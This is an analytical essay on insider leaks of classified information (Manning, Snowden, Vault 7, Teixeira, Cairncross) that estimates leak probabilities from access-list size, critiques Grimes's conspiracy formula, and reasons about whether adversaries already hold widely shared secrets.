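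When a network lets thousands of people look up documents without asking, the need-to-know rule depends on each person's restraint. Neither Manning's supervisor nor an automated check could easily establish whether an analyst looking for patterns in bombings needed reports from a distant province. The gap between access and duties was even larger for Snowden and Teixeira, who maintained networks and could therefore read much of what was on them.

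Copying also became much easier. In 1969 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, had to photocopy the 7,000 pages of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, sheet by sheet over many nights. Manning copied hundreds of thousands of reports in about two weeks while doing her normal work, and the copies fitted in a pocket. When copying takes so little effort, an insider has no reason to choose which files to take. Snowden took so much that the committee doubted whether he knew what was in all of it.

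Monitoring might have made up for some of this, but it failed for a different reason in each case. The CIA's development network barely kept the necessary records. The NSA logged what its staff did on most of its computers, but a rule that flags unusual transfers will not catch an administrator whose job is to transfer files. Teixeira's network did keep the records, and investigators read them after the leak. This last failure is the easiest to fix in principle, because a program could compare a technician's reading with his duties. But it would also flag many people who were merely curious or had taken on an extra task that nobody had written down.

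The government tightened its rules after each case, usually to block the method the last insider had used. After Manning, the Defense Department stopped most computers on its Secret network from writing to removable media, and in October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider threat programmes. Nine months later, Snowden began copying files from Top Secret networks that the Defense Department's restriction did not cover. The CIA improved its main office network but neglected the one that held its hacking tools.

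### What compartments would have stopped

A compartment helps if the would-be leaker is not on its access list and cannot bypass the list. It would have helped much more in some of these cases than in others.

If the Army had opened the Afghan database only to units with work in Afghanistan, Manning could not have copied it from Baghdad. She would still have had the Iraqi reports, which were the larger set. Dividing those by area would have reduced what she could copy much further, but it would also have hindered analysts, who use reports from neighbouring areas to see, for example, that a new type of bomb is spreading. The State Department's tags already worked somewhat like a compartment for its cables. The feed carried only cables tagged for wider sharing, so Manning could not take the others from it.

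Snowden is a harder case because one of the two networks he copied from was built for Top Secret and compartmented information, so it formally had compartments already. But a compartment that includes most of a network's users gives little protection against any one of them. Smaller compartments on separate servers would have limited his bulk downloads. They would have done less to limit what he could reach as an administrator, unless someone else held the keys to encrypted files, and nothing to stop a colleague from giving him credentials. His need for those credentials suggests that some barriers worked until someone with access let him through. The committee's proposed two-person rule for removable media would probably have helped more, since it applies regardless of how a file was reached.

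Vault 7 comes closest to a direct test of whether restricting access limits what an insider can copy. The CIA kept the final versions of its tools in a folder called Gold, which it protected better than the rest of the network. The task force thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have Gold. WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools even though newer ones that were easier to use were in that folder. But Gold was also several terabytes, which made it harder to carry off, so its permissions may only partly explain why it apparently wasn't copied. The task force recommended splitting up tools, knowledge and staff, and enforcing a strict need to know. For that to work against someone like Schulte, the restrictions would have to apply to administrators and backups too.

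Compartments would have suited Teixeira's case best, provided that his work on the network did not let him open them. The assessments of the war in Ukraine that he leaked had many legitimate readers, so an access list short enough to make a leak unlikely would have shut out people who used them. But even a list of several thousand names would have left him off, since his job as a network technician on Cape Cod did not require him to read them.

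## The chance that one of many people gives a secret away

Shortening an access list lowers the chance that somebody on it will leak the secret. How much it helps depends on how often people leak, and a simple formula relates the two.

Suppose each person who can see a secret has the same small chance, p, of disclosing it in any one year, independently of the others. If N people can see the secret, the chance that all of them keep quiet for t years is (1 − p)^(Nt), which is very close to e^(−Npt) when p is small. The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore about 1 − e^(−Npt).

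The product Npt is the expected number of disclosures. Suppose each of the 60 people who need the engine maker's furnace schedule has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it each year, an invented figure that is probably far too high. Over ten years the expected number of disclosures is 60 × 10 × 0.001, or 0.6, and the chance of at least one is 45 percent. The chance is lower than 60 percent because sometimes two or more people leak the schedule. When the product is small, the chance is nearly equal to it, so doubling the number of people nearly doubles the risk. Once the product reaches 3, the chance is 95 percent, and adding more people mostly makes the leak come sooner.

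An organisation usually knows how long it has kept a secret and can estimate how many people have access to it, but it cannot measure p directly.

### Grimes's estimate

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate p in a widely reported paper, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted a way to judge claims that would require a great many people to stay silent, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. He based his estimate on three real scandals that insiders had exposed, using the number of people who might have known about each one and how long it stayed secret.

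| Scandal | People | Years until exposure | Estimated p, per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA programme for spying on internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic methods at the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal came out. He then used the lowest of the three estimates, about 4 in a million, because it was the most generous to conspirators. That estimate comes from PRISM, which Edward Snowden exposed, so it depends on one man's decision.

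With this p, at most about 2,500 people can keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent risk of exposure. Grimes gives the limit as 2,531 in a table and 2,521 in the text, and the simple formula gives 2,508. The limit is about 1,250 people for ten years and 125 for a century.

### The error in his formula

Grimes used 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one of the N people leaks during a year, instead of Np, the expected number of leaks that year. Unlike Np, this probability cannot exceed 1, so his formula limits how fast a large group can fail.

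For a few thousand people the two rates are almost the same. They differ for the Moon landings, where Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak in 1965. At 4.09 leaks per million people a year, that group would produce 1.68 leaks a year on average. Grimes's formula reduces this to 0.81, so he concluded that the chance of exposure would reach 95 percent after 3.68 years. With the simple formula, it would take about 1.8 years. The gap widens with the size of the group. For ten million people, Grimes's formula would still give three years, while the simple formula would give about four weeks.

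The ceiling lowers the calculated chance of a leak, so removing it strengthens his conclusion that enormous conspiracies would soon come out. Removing it changes his estimates of p only slightly. The simple formula gives 3.85 in a million for PRISM.

Readers found a different mistake within days of publication. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) objected to the curves for groups that shrink as their members die. These curves rose and then fell, as if a secret that had come out could become secret again. In *Correction*, published on 1 March, Grimes (2016) fixed the calculation for groups whose size changes but kept the capped rate and the figure of 3.68 years.

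### Five hundred people and 1.4 million

Suppose that 500 people know a secret for ten years. Under the simple formula with the same p, the expected number of disclosures is 500 × 10 × 4.09 in a million, or 0.02, so the chance of a leak is about 2 percent. An organisation with fifty such secrets, each known to a different 500 people, should expect about one of them to leak in a decade.

For 1.4 million people, roughly the number eligible for Top Secret in 2019, the expected number of disclosures is 5.7 a year, or about one every nine weeks. If all of them could read the same document, somebody would almost certainly disclose it within a year. But they have access to different documents, so the disclosures would be spread over whatever each leaker could read.

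These results are only as good as the figure of 4 in a million, and there are good reasons to distrust it.

### Which cases Grimes counted, and whom

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected that Grimes had sampled only secrets that came out. To estimate how often secrets come out, we also need to count those that did not, and outsiders cannot list them. Suppose that for every exposed programme like PRISM, nine others of the same size and age stayed secret. There would then have been one leak among ten times as many people, and p would be about a tenth as large. Grimes acknowledged that his sample might be biased in this way, but thought his generous assumptions elsewhere more than made up for it.

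Grimes's most generous assumption was the number of people who knew. For PRISM he used 30,000, the entire staff of the NSA. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the same leak implies that p is a hundred times larger. The two errors have opposite effects on p, and Grimes's data can't show which is larger.

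It is also unclear whom to count. Hagen argued for counting everyone in a position to find out, who may far outnumber those in on the secret, and suspected that nobody could measure this wider group. Snowden, as an administrator, belonged to it. For technical secrets, the closest equivalent is the number of people who could access the file, which a careful organisation can at least estimate.

The choice of whom to count makes a large difference for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog post *The Mathematics of Conspiracy* gave its workforce as 129,000 and quoted a 1945 *Life* article, which estimated that a few dozen people knew the project's full meaning and perhaps a thousand more knew it involved atoms. At Grimes's rate, the chance of a leak over three years is 79 percent with the whole workforce and about 1 percent with a thousand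 people. The newspapers did not learn of the bomb before Hiroshima, which fits the smaller number better. But Soviet intelligence had spies inside the project, so p must also depend on whether one counts public leaks or covert ones.

Grimes also pooled three very different cases. His estimate of p from the FBI laboratory is 60 times his estimate from PRISM. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so their study was hardly secret in the way a weapon design is. Hagen doubted that Snowden's leak, which required unusual risks and meticulous planning, could show what to expect in general. A single value of p for all three cases therefore means little. Grimes himself expected p to vary markedly between conspiracies, and thought that those that stay hidden probably do so because they involve few people.

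### When people are not alike

The formula treats every person as equally likely to leak. Suppose instead that one person in 10,000 has a 4 percent chance of leaking each year and everyone else has none. The average chance per person is still about 4 in a million a year. In a random group of 500 people, the chance of a leak over ten years falls only from 2.0 to 1.7 percent. But about 95 percent of such groups contain no risky person and face no risk, while a group that contains one has about a one-in-three chance of a leak. An employer who could identify these people would reduce the risk far more by excluding them than by halving the number of people who know the secret.

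*Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) found differences between spies who were caught at the first attempt and those who succeeded. The study came from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Pentagon set up in 1986 after discovering that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had been selling secrets for some 20 years. PERSEREC's latest count, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), describes the 1980s as a decade of young military "wannabe" spies, many with only a high school education, who often failed.

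The 1980s also show that people don't decide to spy independently of one another. Of the 209 Americans Herbig studied, 74 began spying in that decade, compared with 68 in the previous 33 years. The Soviet Union was a steady buyer, and many servicemen wanted money. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, found that money was the main motive in 55 percent of 139 cases, and the only motive for 71 percent of the enlisted personnel among them. A change in pay, or in what foreign governments will offer, can therefore make thousands of people more likely to spy at the same time, as can an unpopular war.

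Some spies also recruit others. Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer who spied for Cuba, recruited her friend Ana Montes, who became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Herbig found that 40 percent of those who began spying after 1990 were recruits, and that family or friends had recruited two-fifths of these. At a given average rate of disclosure, this clustering makes any particular secret less likely to get out, because several disclosures may come from the same office and concern the same material. It also makes a decade with few disclosures a poor guide to the next one.

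### When one person holds many secrets

The formula gives the chance that one secret leaks, but not how many other secrets the leaker takes. Manning and Snowden each took whole archives.

Suppose a firm has 100 secrets and 5,000 employees who each need to see at least one of them. It can give each secret to a separate group of 50 people or put all 100 on a drive that everyone can open. At Grimes's rate, the chance that some employee leaks something within ten years is about 18 percent either way, since the employees are the same. With separate groups, a leaker can take only one secret, so the expected loss over the decade is 0.2 secrets. With the shared drive, a leaker can copy all 100, so the expected loss is about 18 secrets, nearly a hundred times as many.

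The firm would not notice the difference in most decades, because in both cases the most likely outcome is no leak. After ten years without a leak, it might reasonably conclude that the shared drive was safe.

### Counting spies among cleared people

A better way to estimate p is to count every disclosure by members of a known population. That population includes the people who kept their secrets, whom Grimes's method leaves out. Americans with security clearances are a suitable population because the government has published their approximate number for some years, and PERSEREC has compiled the known cases of spying.

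Herbig's 209 cases come from public sources. They include people who tried to spy and failed, and people such as Manning and Snowden who gave secrets to the press. Most were convicted of espionage or related crimes, but some defected or died before trial. The table adds up her figures on the clearances they held when they began.

| Spying began | All cases | Held a clearance | Held none | Unknown | Cleared spies per year |
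|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 12 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 21 | 3 | 5.0 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 29 | 1 | 1.4 |

About 3.2 million people held clearances in 1993, and around 5 million did two decades later. At 1.4 spies a year, that is 0.3 to 0.4 per million cleared people a year, about a tenth of Grimes's figure. The rate was higher in the 1980s. According to the Federation of American Scientists, more people held clearances then than in 1993, so five spies a year would mean at most 1.6 per million a year.

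These rates count only known spies. According to a National Academies appendix on weighing the costs of screening employees for spies, a full estimate would add the spies whom the authorities caught but did not publicly report, and an estimate of those they never caught, then divide the total by the number of people with access to critical information. Adding these spies raises the rate, and so does the smaller divisor, because fewer people have access to critical information than have clearances.

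Herbig agrees that there are undoubtedly more cases, some not yet public and others undiscovered. A case can take decades to surface. Cuban intelligence recruited Velazquez in 1983, the FBI learned of her only when Montes confessed in 2002, and the public first heard of her in 2013. The total for 1990 to 2015 will therefore probably grow as investigators find more people who began spying in those years.

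The table also omits some people who used to have access. Of the 62 spies without a clearance, ten relied on their memory of classified information and two had kept some to sell. Another 21 had an accomplice with current access. The count leaves out officials who talk to journalists without being caught, so it is an especially poor guide to public leaks. But about a quarter of the people who began after 1990 failed to pass anything on, so the number of attempts overstates the number of successful disclosures.

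The estimated chance that someone is a spy depends as much on the population chosen as on the number of spies counted. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, found about one identified native-born spy per 13.1 million people a year from 1990 to 2019. That is a fair measure of how likely an ordinary American is to be a spy, but most Americans have no secrets to sell. The rate among people with security clearances is several times higher, even by the lower estimate above.

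Estimates that try to include uncaught spies can be much higher. In testimony to Congress in 2001, which FAS has posted, a polygraph expert recalled his 1994 estimate that there might be at most 3 spies in a population of 10,000. If a spy typically stays active for five years, that means up to 60 new spies per million people a year, some 15 times Grimes's figure. The estimate came from someone who believed in the value of polygraph tests, but no public count can rule it out.

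### Whether defectors are rare

The PERSEREC figures can also be read as more reassuring. Millions of Americans have held clearances since 1947, and Herbig found only 138 who held one when they began to spy. At the rate since 1990, a person who holds a clearance for 30 years has about a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a known spy. Evidently, either vetting, loyalty and the fear of prison stop nearly everyone, or would-be sellers have few buyers they can safely approach.

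Foreign services seem to find it difficult to recruit spies. According to Heuer's government training paper on insider threats, about 75 percent of cleared Americans arrested for espionage over 20 years had either volunteered or been recruited by a close friend who had. A foreign service must find, without being noticed, one of the few cleared people willing to sell secrets. If willing sellers were common, foreign services would presumably have found more of them.

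To overturn this reading, undetected spies would have to make up about nine in ten of all spies since 1990, which would bring the true rate up to Grimes's 4 in a million. That share seems high, though some spies do go undetected for a long time. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years before the FBI arrested them in 2009.

But a widely shared secret can get out even if defectors are rare. The table shows the chance of at least one disclosure in ten years, both at the rate of known spies since 1990 and at Grimes's rate, assuming everyone counted has access to the same secret.

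| People with access | At 0.4 per million a year | At 4.09 per million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 98% |
| 1.4 million | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A secret open to 1.4 million people is almost certain to be disclosed within ten years at either rate. A secret known to 60 people will probably survive the decade, since the chance of a disclosure is only about 4 percent even at the polygraph expert's maximum. The rate matters most for lists of a few thousand to a hundred thousand people, which is the size of many large weapons programmes and shared networks. At the expert's maximum, a list of 5,000 would have a 95 percent chance of a disclosure in ten years, compared with 2 percent at the rate of known spies.

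## Whether wide access means that adversaries already know

Some writers conclude that foreign intelligence services must already have any secret that thousands of people can reach. Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the NSA, came close to this in June 2013, just after the first Snowden stories. He told Temple-Raston, in *Secrets Just As Hard To Maintain As Privacy In Digital Age*, that if a thousand people have access to a Top Secret document, it is in an important sense "not so secret anymore". Brenner was describing how easily people could now walk out with files, and he did not claim that any particular country had them.

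The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2015), in *China and Russia Almost Definitely Have the Snowden Docs*, did make that claim. He believed that both countries had all the files Snowden took, and had obtained them "well before Snowden took them" by breaking into the NSA's networks. His reasoning, and most arguments like it, can be set out in four steps:

1. Many people or machines can reach the secret.
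2. A capable adversary has recruited one of those people or hacked one of those machines.
3. That source could find this particular secret and get it out.
4. The adversary recognised what it had and kept it.

Someone who is 90 percent sure of each of the four steps, given the steps before it, should be only about 66 percent sure that the adversary has the secret.

### Where the argument can fail

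It is usually easy to show that many people can reach a secret, but counting everyone with a clearance exaggerates the number. The number who could reach Snowden's files was probably large enough to worry about, because he was one of several administrators and had collected the files without setting off an alarm. *How Can the U.S. Know Its Secrets Are Safe?*, a column in Government Executive, argued that Snowden had no superhuman ability to steal documents, so someone else could have taken similar files and quietly sold them.

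Schneier's case that an adversary had got in rests mostly on what intelligence services can do. Secret NSA documents showed that by 2008 the agency's hackers could copy data from highly secured computers, even some with no internet connection. He thought it reasonable to assume that other countries could do the same, and that everyone had improved since. He also noted that Russia had recently hacked the White House's network and China had recently hacked databases of government personnel. A US intelligence official had told him privately that, knowing how deep the Americans were in their enemies' networks, he worried that the enemies were just as deep in American ones.

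The government networks in Schneier's examples were unclassified, as he acknowledged, though he thought the same techniques worked on classified ones. His evidence makes it plausible that Russia or China could have entered the NSA's networks, but a service that can break into other well-defended networks may still have failed to break into the NSA's. The counts of known spies do not settle the question either, because they leave out hacking.

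An adversary with a source inside still has to reach the right file. A spy in the payroll office can copy payroll records, and an intruder who controls a clerk's computer starts with the clerk's files. Even Snowden, an administrator, needed colleagues' credentials to reach some of what he wanted. If the network has no internet connection, someone or something also has to carry the files out.

Finally, someone on the adversary's side has to read the material, believe it and pass it to a person who can use it. During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence had several spies in senior British posts, now known as the Cambridge Five, but suspected them of being too good to be true. According to one later report, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Cambridge Five*, about half of the documents they supplied were never read in Moscow.

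### Who held Snowden's files

American officials suspected in 2013 that China and Russia had copied Snowden's files, because he had gone first to Hong Kong and then to Moscow. The Nation's *Did Russia, China Harvest Snowden's Secrets?* quotes a former senior intelligence official who had served in Russia and told The Washington Post, "That stuff is gone." He was certain that Chinese intelligence had got hold of it right away.

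Snowden said that he gave nothing to China and took nothing to Russia, and that he had encrypted the files so that even he could no longer open them. Schneier believed him, because encrypting the files this way would have been sensible and easy. Snowden only had to encrypt the archive with a long random key, post pieces of it to friends around the world and forget the key.

The dispute resumed in June 2015, when The Sunday Times cited anonymous British sources who said that Russia and China had cracked the Snowden files. According to the ITPro article *Bruce Schneier*, the newspaper put the number of files at more than a million and reported that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had pulled spies out of operations as a result. Tech Monitor reported that Glenn Greenwald, who had published the first Snowden stories, replied that the Sunday Times article "offers zero evidence or confirmation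 for any of its claims".

Schneier also thought the article was terrible, but he agreed that Russia and China had the documents. He suggested that they could have taken them from the NSA's own networks or from the computers of journalists who were working on the files. In a follow-up the same day, *Do the Russians and Chinese Have the Snowden Documents?*, Schneier (2015) put the odds that other nations had failed to hack any of those computers at "zero". He accepted that Snowden "has to own that", because Snowden had moved the files from a well-protected network to people with weaker security.

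If adversaries obtained the Snowden archive, they more likely took it from the journalists' computers. From June 2013, intelligence services around the world knew that a handful of reporters held it, so an intruder would have known where to look and that the material was important. But nobody has published proof that such a theft happened.

Schneier's evidence does not justify his certainty about the earlier theft from the NSA. He argued that the agency had so few controls that it had to guess from newspaper stories what Snowden had taken. The House Intelligence Committee later described a detailed forensic reconstruction, so his description fits the CIA after Vault 7 better than it fits the NSA. He also claimed that Russia and China had all the files. Snowden had gathered them from several agencies' internal pages and his colleagues' personal drives, and an intruder would have had to search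 the same places to get them all. It is much more plausible that Russia or China had some of the same documents.

The British sources did offer one piece of behavioral evidence, which was that the adversaries had started to target British agents. Schneier answered that the documents don't discuss agents, and that two years had passed since Snowden handed them over. If he was right, the targeting is weak evidence of who had the archive.

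### Bletchley Park's two adversaries

Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German ciphers during the Second World War, is a better test because its records are now open. About 9,000 people worked there over the course of the war. The British government did not admit until 1974 that it had read German ciphers on a massive scale, according to *Delusions of Intelligence*, a history of the episode, but the Soviet Union had known since the war.

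Its source was John Cairncross, a British civil servant. According to *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years* (Markson, 2025), he confessed to an MI5 officer in 1964 that Soviet intelligence had recruited him in 1936. During the war he arranged a transfer to Bletchley Park, where he translated decrypted German messages. Some had been encrypted on a machine that senior German commanders used, which the British called Tunny.

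According to NSA's *History Today* (2015), Cairncross's information most likely helped the Soviet Union prepare for the German offensive at Kursk in 1943. Winston Churchill was already sending Moscow warnings about the offensive that hid their source, but Cairncross's material was more detailed, and Stalin trusted information more when he got it secretly. Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross* cites *The Mitrokhin Archive* for the claim that his decrypts let Soviet aircraft strike German airfields first and destroy more than 500 planes. It also cites KGB files for a total of 5,832 documents from him between 1941 and 1945. Cairncross told MI5 that he had passed on only summaries of the decrypts. The interviewer thought he was too poor a liar to be hiding anything, but Cairncross had an obvious reason to play down what he had done.

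His job was narrow. He barely knew Alan Turing, and he later wrote that he never met some of the more important people in his own building. Bletchley Park kept its staff apart so that few of them could explain how the codebreaking worked. But even without knowing how it worked, a translator could reveal that Britain could read the messages, or what they said.

The NSA found no evidence that British intelligence knew about John Cairncross's spying at the time. Investigators came to suspect him after two other Cambridge spies, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to the Soviet Union in 1951 and left behind papers, including one in Cairncross's handwriting. The public learned about him only in 1979, when he confessed to a journalist, so the lack of news reports for about thirty years did not show that the secret was safe.

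Cairncross's case also shows why an average rate of disclosure can mislead. At Grimes's rate of about 4 disclosures per million people a year, a secret shared by 9,000 people for four years would have about a one in seven chance of being disclosed. But Cairncross was already a Soviet agent when he sought the transfer. A determined intelligence service can direct its agents to the most valuable secrets, so those are more likely to leak than an ordinary file with the same number of readers.

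Germany had more reason than anyone to learn what Bletchley Park was doing, but its conduct shows that it did not know. If it had known, it would have replaced Enigma, its main cipher machine, or used it to send false information. Instead, it kept using Enigma throughout the war. According to *Delusions of Intelligence*, German experts investigated internally many times and each time concluded that their ciphers were secure, while the Allies went on breaking more of them.

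An adversary can have part of a secret in its files and still act as if it knew nothing. According to Meyer's declassified article *Der Fall WICHER*, the Germans found documents in 1939, including decrypted messages, showing that a Polish organisation had been reading Enigma. Neither the documents nor interrogations revealed how the Poles had done it. The Germans changed some of their procedures and dropped the matter, and they still believed Enigma was secure when more evidence of the Polish success turned up in 1943. Ratcliff (2003), in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, blames the German experts' confidence on statistical reasoning that neglected the practical mathematics of cipher machines.

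One foreign power used a spy to learn the secret that 9,000 people shared, while another failed to learn it despite a strong incentive. The number of people with access was the same in both cases. The outcomes differed because only one of the countries had a spy in place, which the British could not have worked out from the number of people with access.

### NSA tools in Chinese hands

Chinese hackers used NSA tools for up to two or three years before the tools became public. This is the best modern evidence that an adversary can hold a secret before a public leak, but it is weaker support than it first seems for the argument that wide access means adversaries already know.

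The tools were exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software, and a backdoor, which lets a hacker back into a computer after breaking in. They belonged to a hacking group that security firms call the Equation Group and believe to be part of the NSA. In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014*, thought the Shadow Brokers were probably Russian hackers affiliated with their government.

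Two security firms later worked out what had happened. Symantec's *Buckeye* covered a Chinese group of that name, and Check Point's *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) another group, APT31.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The Equation Group has an exploit called EpMe |
| October 2014 | APT31 has a working copy of EpMe |
| May 2015 | APT31 completes a tool built around the copy, which Check Point calls Jian |
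| March 2016 | Buckeye uses a version of the Equation Group's backdoor, DoublePulsar, in Hong Kong and Belgium |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers start to release Equation Group tools |
| March 2017 | Microsoft fixes the flaw behind EpMe and several others that the tools exploit |
| April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish their last large batch, including EpMe and DoublePulsar |

Itkin and Cohen used small oddities in the code to establish who had copied whom. Both exploits used the same arbitrary numbers and the same meaningless pair of Asian characters, which made independent discovery very unlikely. Jian also contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw, so a programmer writing Jian from scratch would have had no reason to include that code. The Equation Group's exploit had it because it shared a component with a second exploit, EpMo, that did work on Windows 2000.

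The copiers did not fully understand what they had. They mislabelled the flaw as an "overflow", a different kind of error, in a message they left in the code, and they changed some settings in a way that made no sense. Jian worked anyway. Staff at Lockheed Martin, the American defence contractor, caught it and were worried enough to report it to Microsoft.

It is less clear how the groups got the tools. Symantec thought Buckeye might have reconstructed its version from network traffic captured during an Equation Group attack, and found less support for theft from a poorly secured server or a leak by a rogue insider. CERT-EU (2019), the European Union's computer security team, listed the route as unknown. For EpMe, Itkin and Cohen think that APT31 had the actual files. It could have captured them during an American attack on a Chinese target, or on a third party's network that it was also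 watching, or by breaking into the Equation Group's own infrastructure.

Most of these routes don't depend on how many people at the NSA could open the files. A hacker delivers an exploit to an enemy's computer every time he uses it, and the enemy may be watching, so the NSA could have lost the tools this way even if only ten people had access to them.

Both groups also seem to have had only part of the toolkit. Buckeye never used the framework that Equation Group hackers ran their tools from, and Symantec took this as a sign that Buckeye had obtained only a few of the tools. Check Point found no indication that APT31 had EpMo, which was in the same toolkit as EpMe. If either group had broken into the place where the NSA stored the tools, it would probably have taken everything. The groups might have stolen more and left the best tools unused, but the simplest explanation is that they had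 only the tools they had seen used.

Other cases may have gone unnoticed. Check Point searched for unusual features of the Chinese exploit and found them in the files that the Shadow Brokers had published. Without those files, researchers would still think APT31 had written the exploit. When an adversary steals a secret that nobody publishes, investigators have no original to compare with the adversary's version.

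### What an adversary's behaviour can tell the owner

Access gives a starting estimate of whether an adversary knows a secret, and the adversary's conduct should then raise or lower it. Bayes' rule says by how much. The odds that the adversary knows, after the owner has seen how it behaves, are

odds before × (chance of that behaviour if it knows ÷ chance of that behaviour if it does not).

Suppose the United States reads a foreign army's messages through a flaw in its radios, and thousands of people can open the file that describes the flaw. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that there is a 50 percent chance that the army's intelligence service has a source among those people or their machines, a 60 percent chance that such a source could find and copy the file, and a 70 percent chance that the service would understand the file and pass it on. Multiplying these gives a 21 percent chance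 that the army knows about the flaw.

The army then keeps using the radios for five years. If it did not know about the flaw, the chance of this would be perhaps 95 percent rather than 100, since it might have bought new radios anyway. If it did know, the chance would be, say, 20 percent, because it would keep them only if it wanted to protect its source or send false messages, or if nobody believed the report. The odds that the army knows therefore fall from 0.27 to 0.056, or from a 21 percent chance to about 5 percent.

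The next table adds two more observations. In the first, the army withdraws the radios. In the second, five years pass without a rival country's engines running hotter. The secret there is the engine maker's casting process, and the chance that the rival knows it also starts at 21 percent. A rival that had stolen the process might need more than five years to use it, so the chance of seeing no change is 70 percent if the rival knows the process and 95 percent if it does not. The last column starts from a 95 percent chance that the adversary knows, which is close to Schneier's confidence about the Snowden files.

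| What the owner sees | Chance the adversary knows, starting from 21% | Starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| The army keeps the radios | 5% | 80% |
| The army withdraws the radios | 81% | 99.7% |
| No hotter engine | 16% | 93% |

The army's conduct is evidence of whether it knows the secret about the radios, because it could act on the secret at once and doing so would be visible. Conduct is weak evidence about the casting process. Someone who starts out 95 percent sure that the army knows about the radios will still think it probably knows after seeing five years of normal radio use, which is a good reason to ask where the 95 percent came from.

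A clever adversary tries to behave as if it did not know the secret. If an army that knew would still keep its radios with 50 percent probability to protect its source, five years of normal use would lower the estimated chance that it knows only to 12 percent. Britain and the Soviet Union both had reason to hide what they knew during the war, and an intelligence service that deceives well can leave its enemy's estimate almost unchanged.

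The absence of alarms on the owner's own network is often nearly worthless as evidence that nothing has been stolen. The CIA investigators conceded that the agency might never have noticed a quiet theft of its hacking tools, and they thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on its specialised systems. This doesn't mean that any state had taken those data. But if 95 percent of thefts would go unnoticed, a year without an alarm lowers the estimated chance of theft only from 21 percent to 20. If the network caught four thefts in five, the same year would lower it to 5 percent. Good monitoring is therefore useful even when nobody steals anything, because the absence of alarms then gives the owner some reassurance.

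The owner should also treat secrets on the same network as connected, because an intruder on one server may have copied everything there. If the army suddenly withdraws its radios, which may mean that a secret about them has leaked, the owner should worry more about the other files on that server. Ten files on one server therefore don't give ten independent chances that at least one is still secret.

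### Planning as if the secret were lost

Many who argue that wide access means adversaries already have a secret conclude that its owners should prepare for the loss even if they can't confirm it. Schneier wrote that "we simply have to assume that even our classified networks have been penetrated." Lieutenant General Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, applied a similar rule to Snowden: "Everything that he touched, we assume that he took." Officials cited the cost of acting on this assumption as part of the damage Snowden did. The Government Executive column replied that the cost might have been justified whatever he had taken, because security was so poor that others could have taken the same files.

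This conclusion is sound even if the adversary probably doesn't know. Suppose that the adversary's knowledge of the radio flaw would cost the United States $100 million, and that a backup way to read the messages would cost $10 million and prevent the loss. The backup is worth buying if there is a 21 percent chance that the adversary knows, because the expected loss is $21 million, but not if the chance is 5 percent, because the expected loss is only $5 million.

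But precautions have drawbacks, and an owner who assumed that every secret was lost would take precautions everywhere. If Britain had assumed during the war that Germany knew about Bletchley Park, it might have stopped trusting its best source of intelligence. If MI6 did pull agents out because of the Snowden files, it gave up whatever they would have reported. Owners should focus on precautions that are easy to take and guard against the worst losses, such as replacing keys and passwords that too many people have seen.

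### Why publication can still do harm

People often also conclude from this argument that publishing a secret does no harm if adversaries already have it. Techdirt's article *Bruce Schneier* moved toward this conclusion by calling it "quite dubious" that Russia and China had learned anything particularly new or useful from the Snowden documents. That claim covers only those two countries, and even for them it depends on Schneier being right.

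Even if one adversary has a secret, others may not. In the year before DoublePulsar became public, Buckeye used it, as far as Symantec could tell, only against targets in Hong Kong and Belgium, probably to steal information. After the Shadow Brokers published the tools, many criminals and governments rushed to use them. One of the published exploits, EternalBlue, was used in WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world in May 2017 and demanded a ransom. *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (Axios, 2019) puts the damage from WannaCry and a later attack, NotPetya, at billions of dollars each. Itkin and Cohen put WannaCry's cost in the hundreds of millions, but either figure is far more than any damage publicly attributed to Buckeye's use of the same tools. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw in March, so the damage fell on people who had not installed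 the update.

Publication can also give an adversary the rest of a secret it only partly knew. Buckeye already had a few of the tools, and in April 2017 it could download the full set.

Adversaries can also benefit from confirmation of what they already have evidence for. Germany captured documents in 1939 that pointed to Enigma's weakness, but it explained them away. A British newspaper story about Bletchley Park in 1942 would have contained much the same information, but it would probably have led Germany to replace the machine. Until 1943, the Soviet Union distrusted most of what its British spies sent, and an official admission would have removed that doubt.

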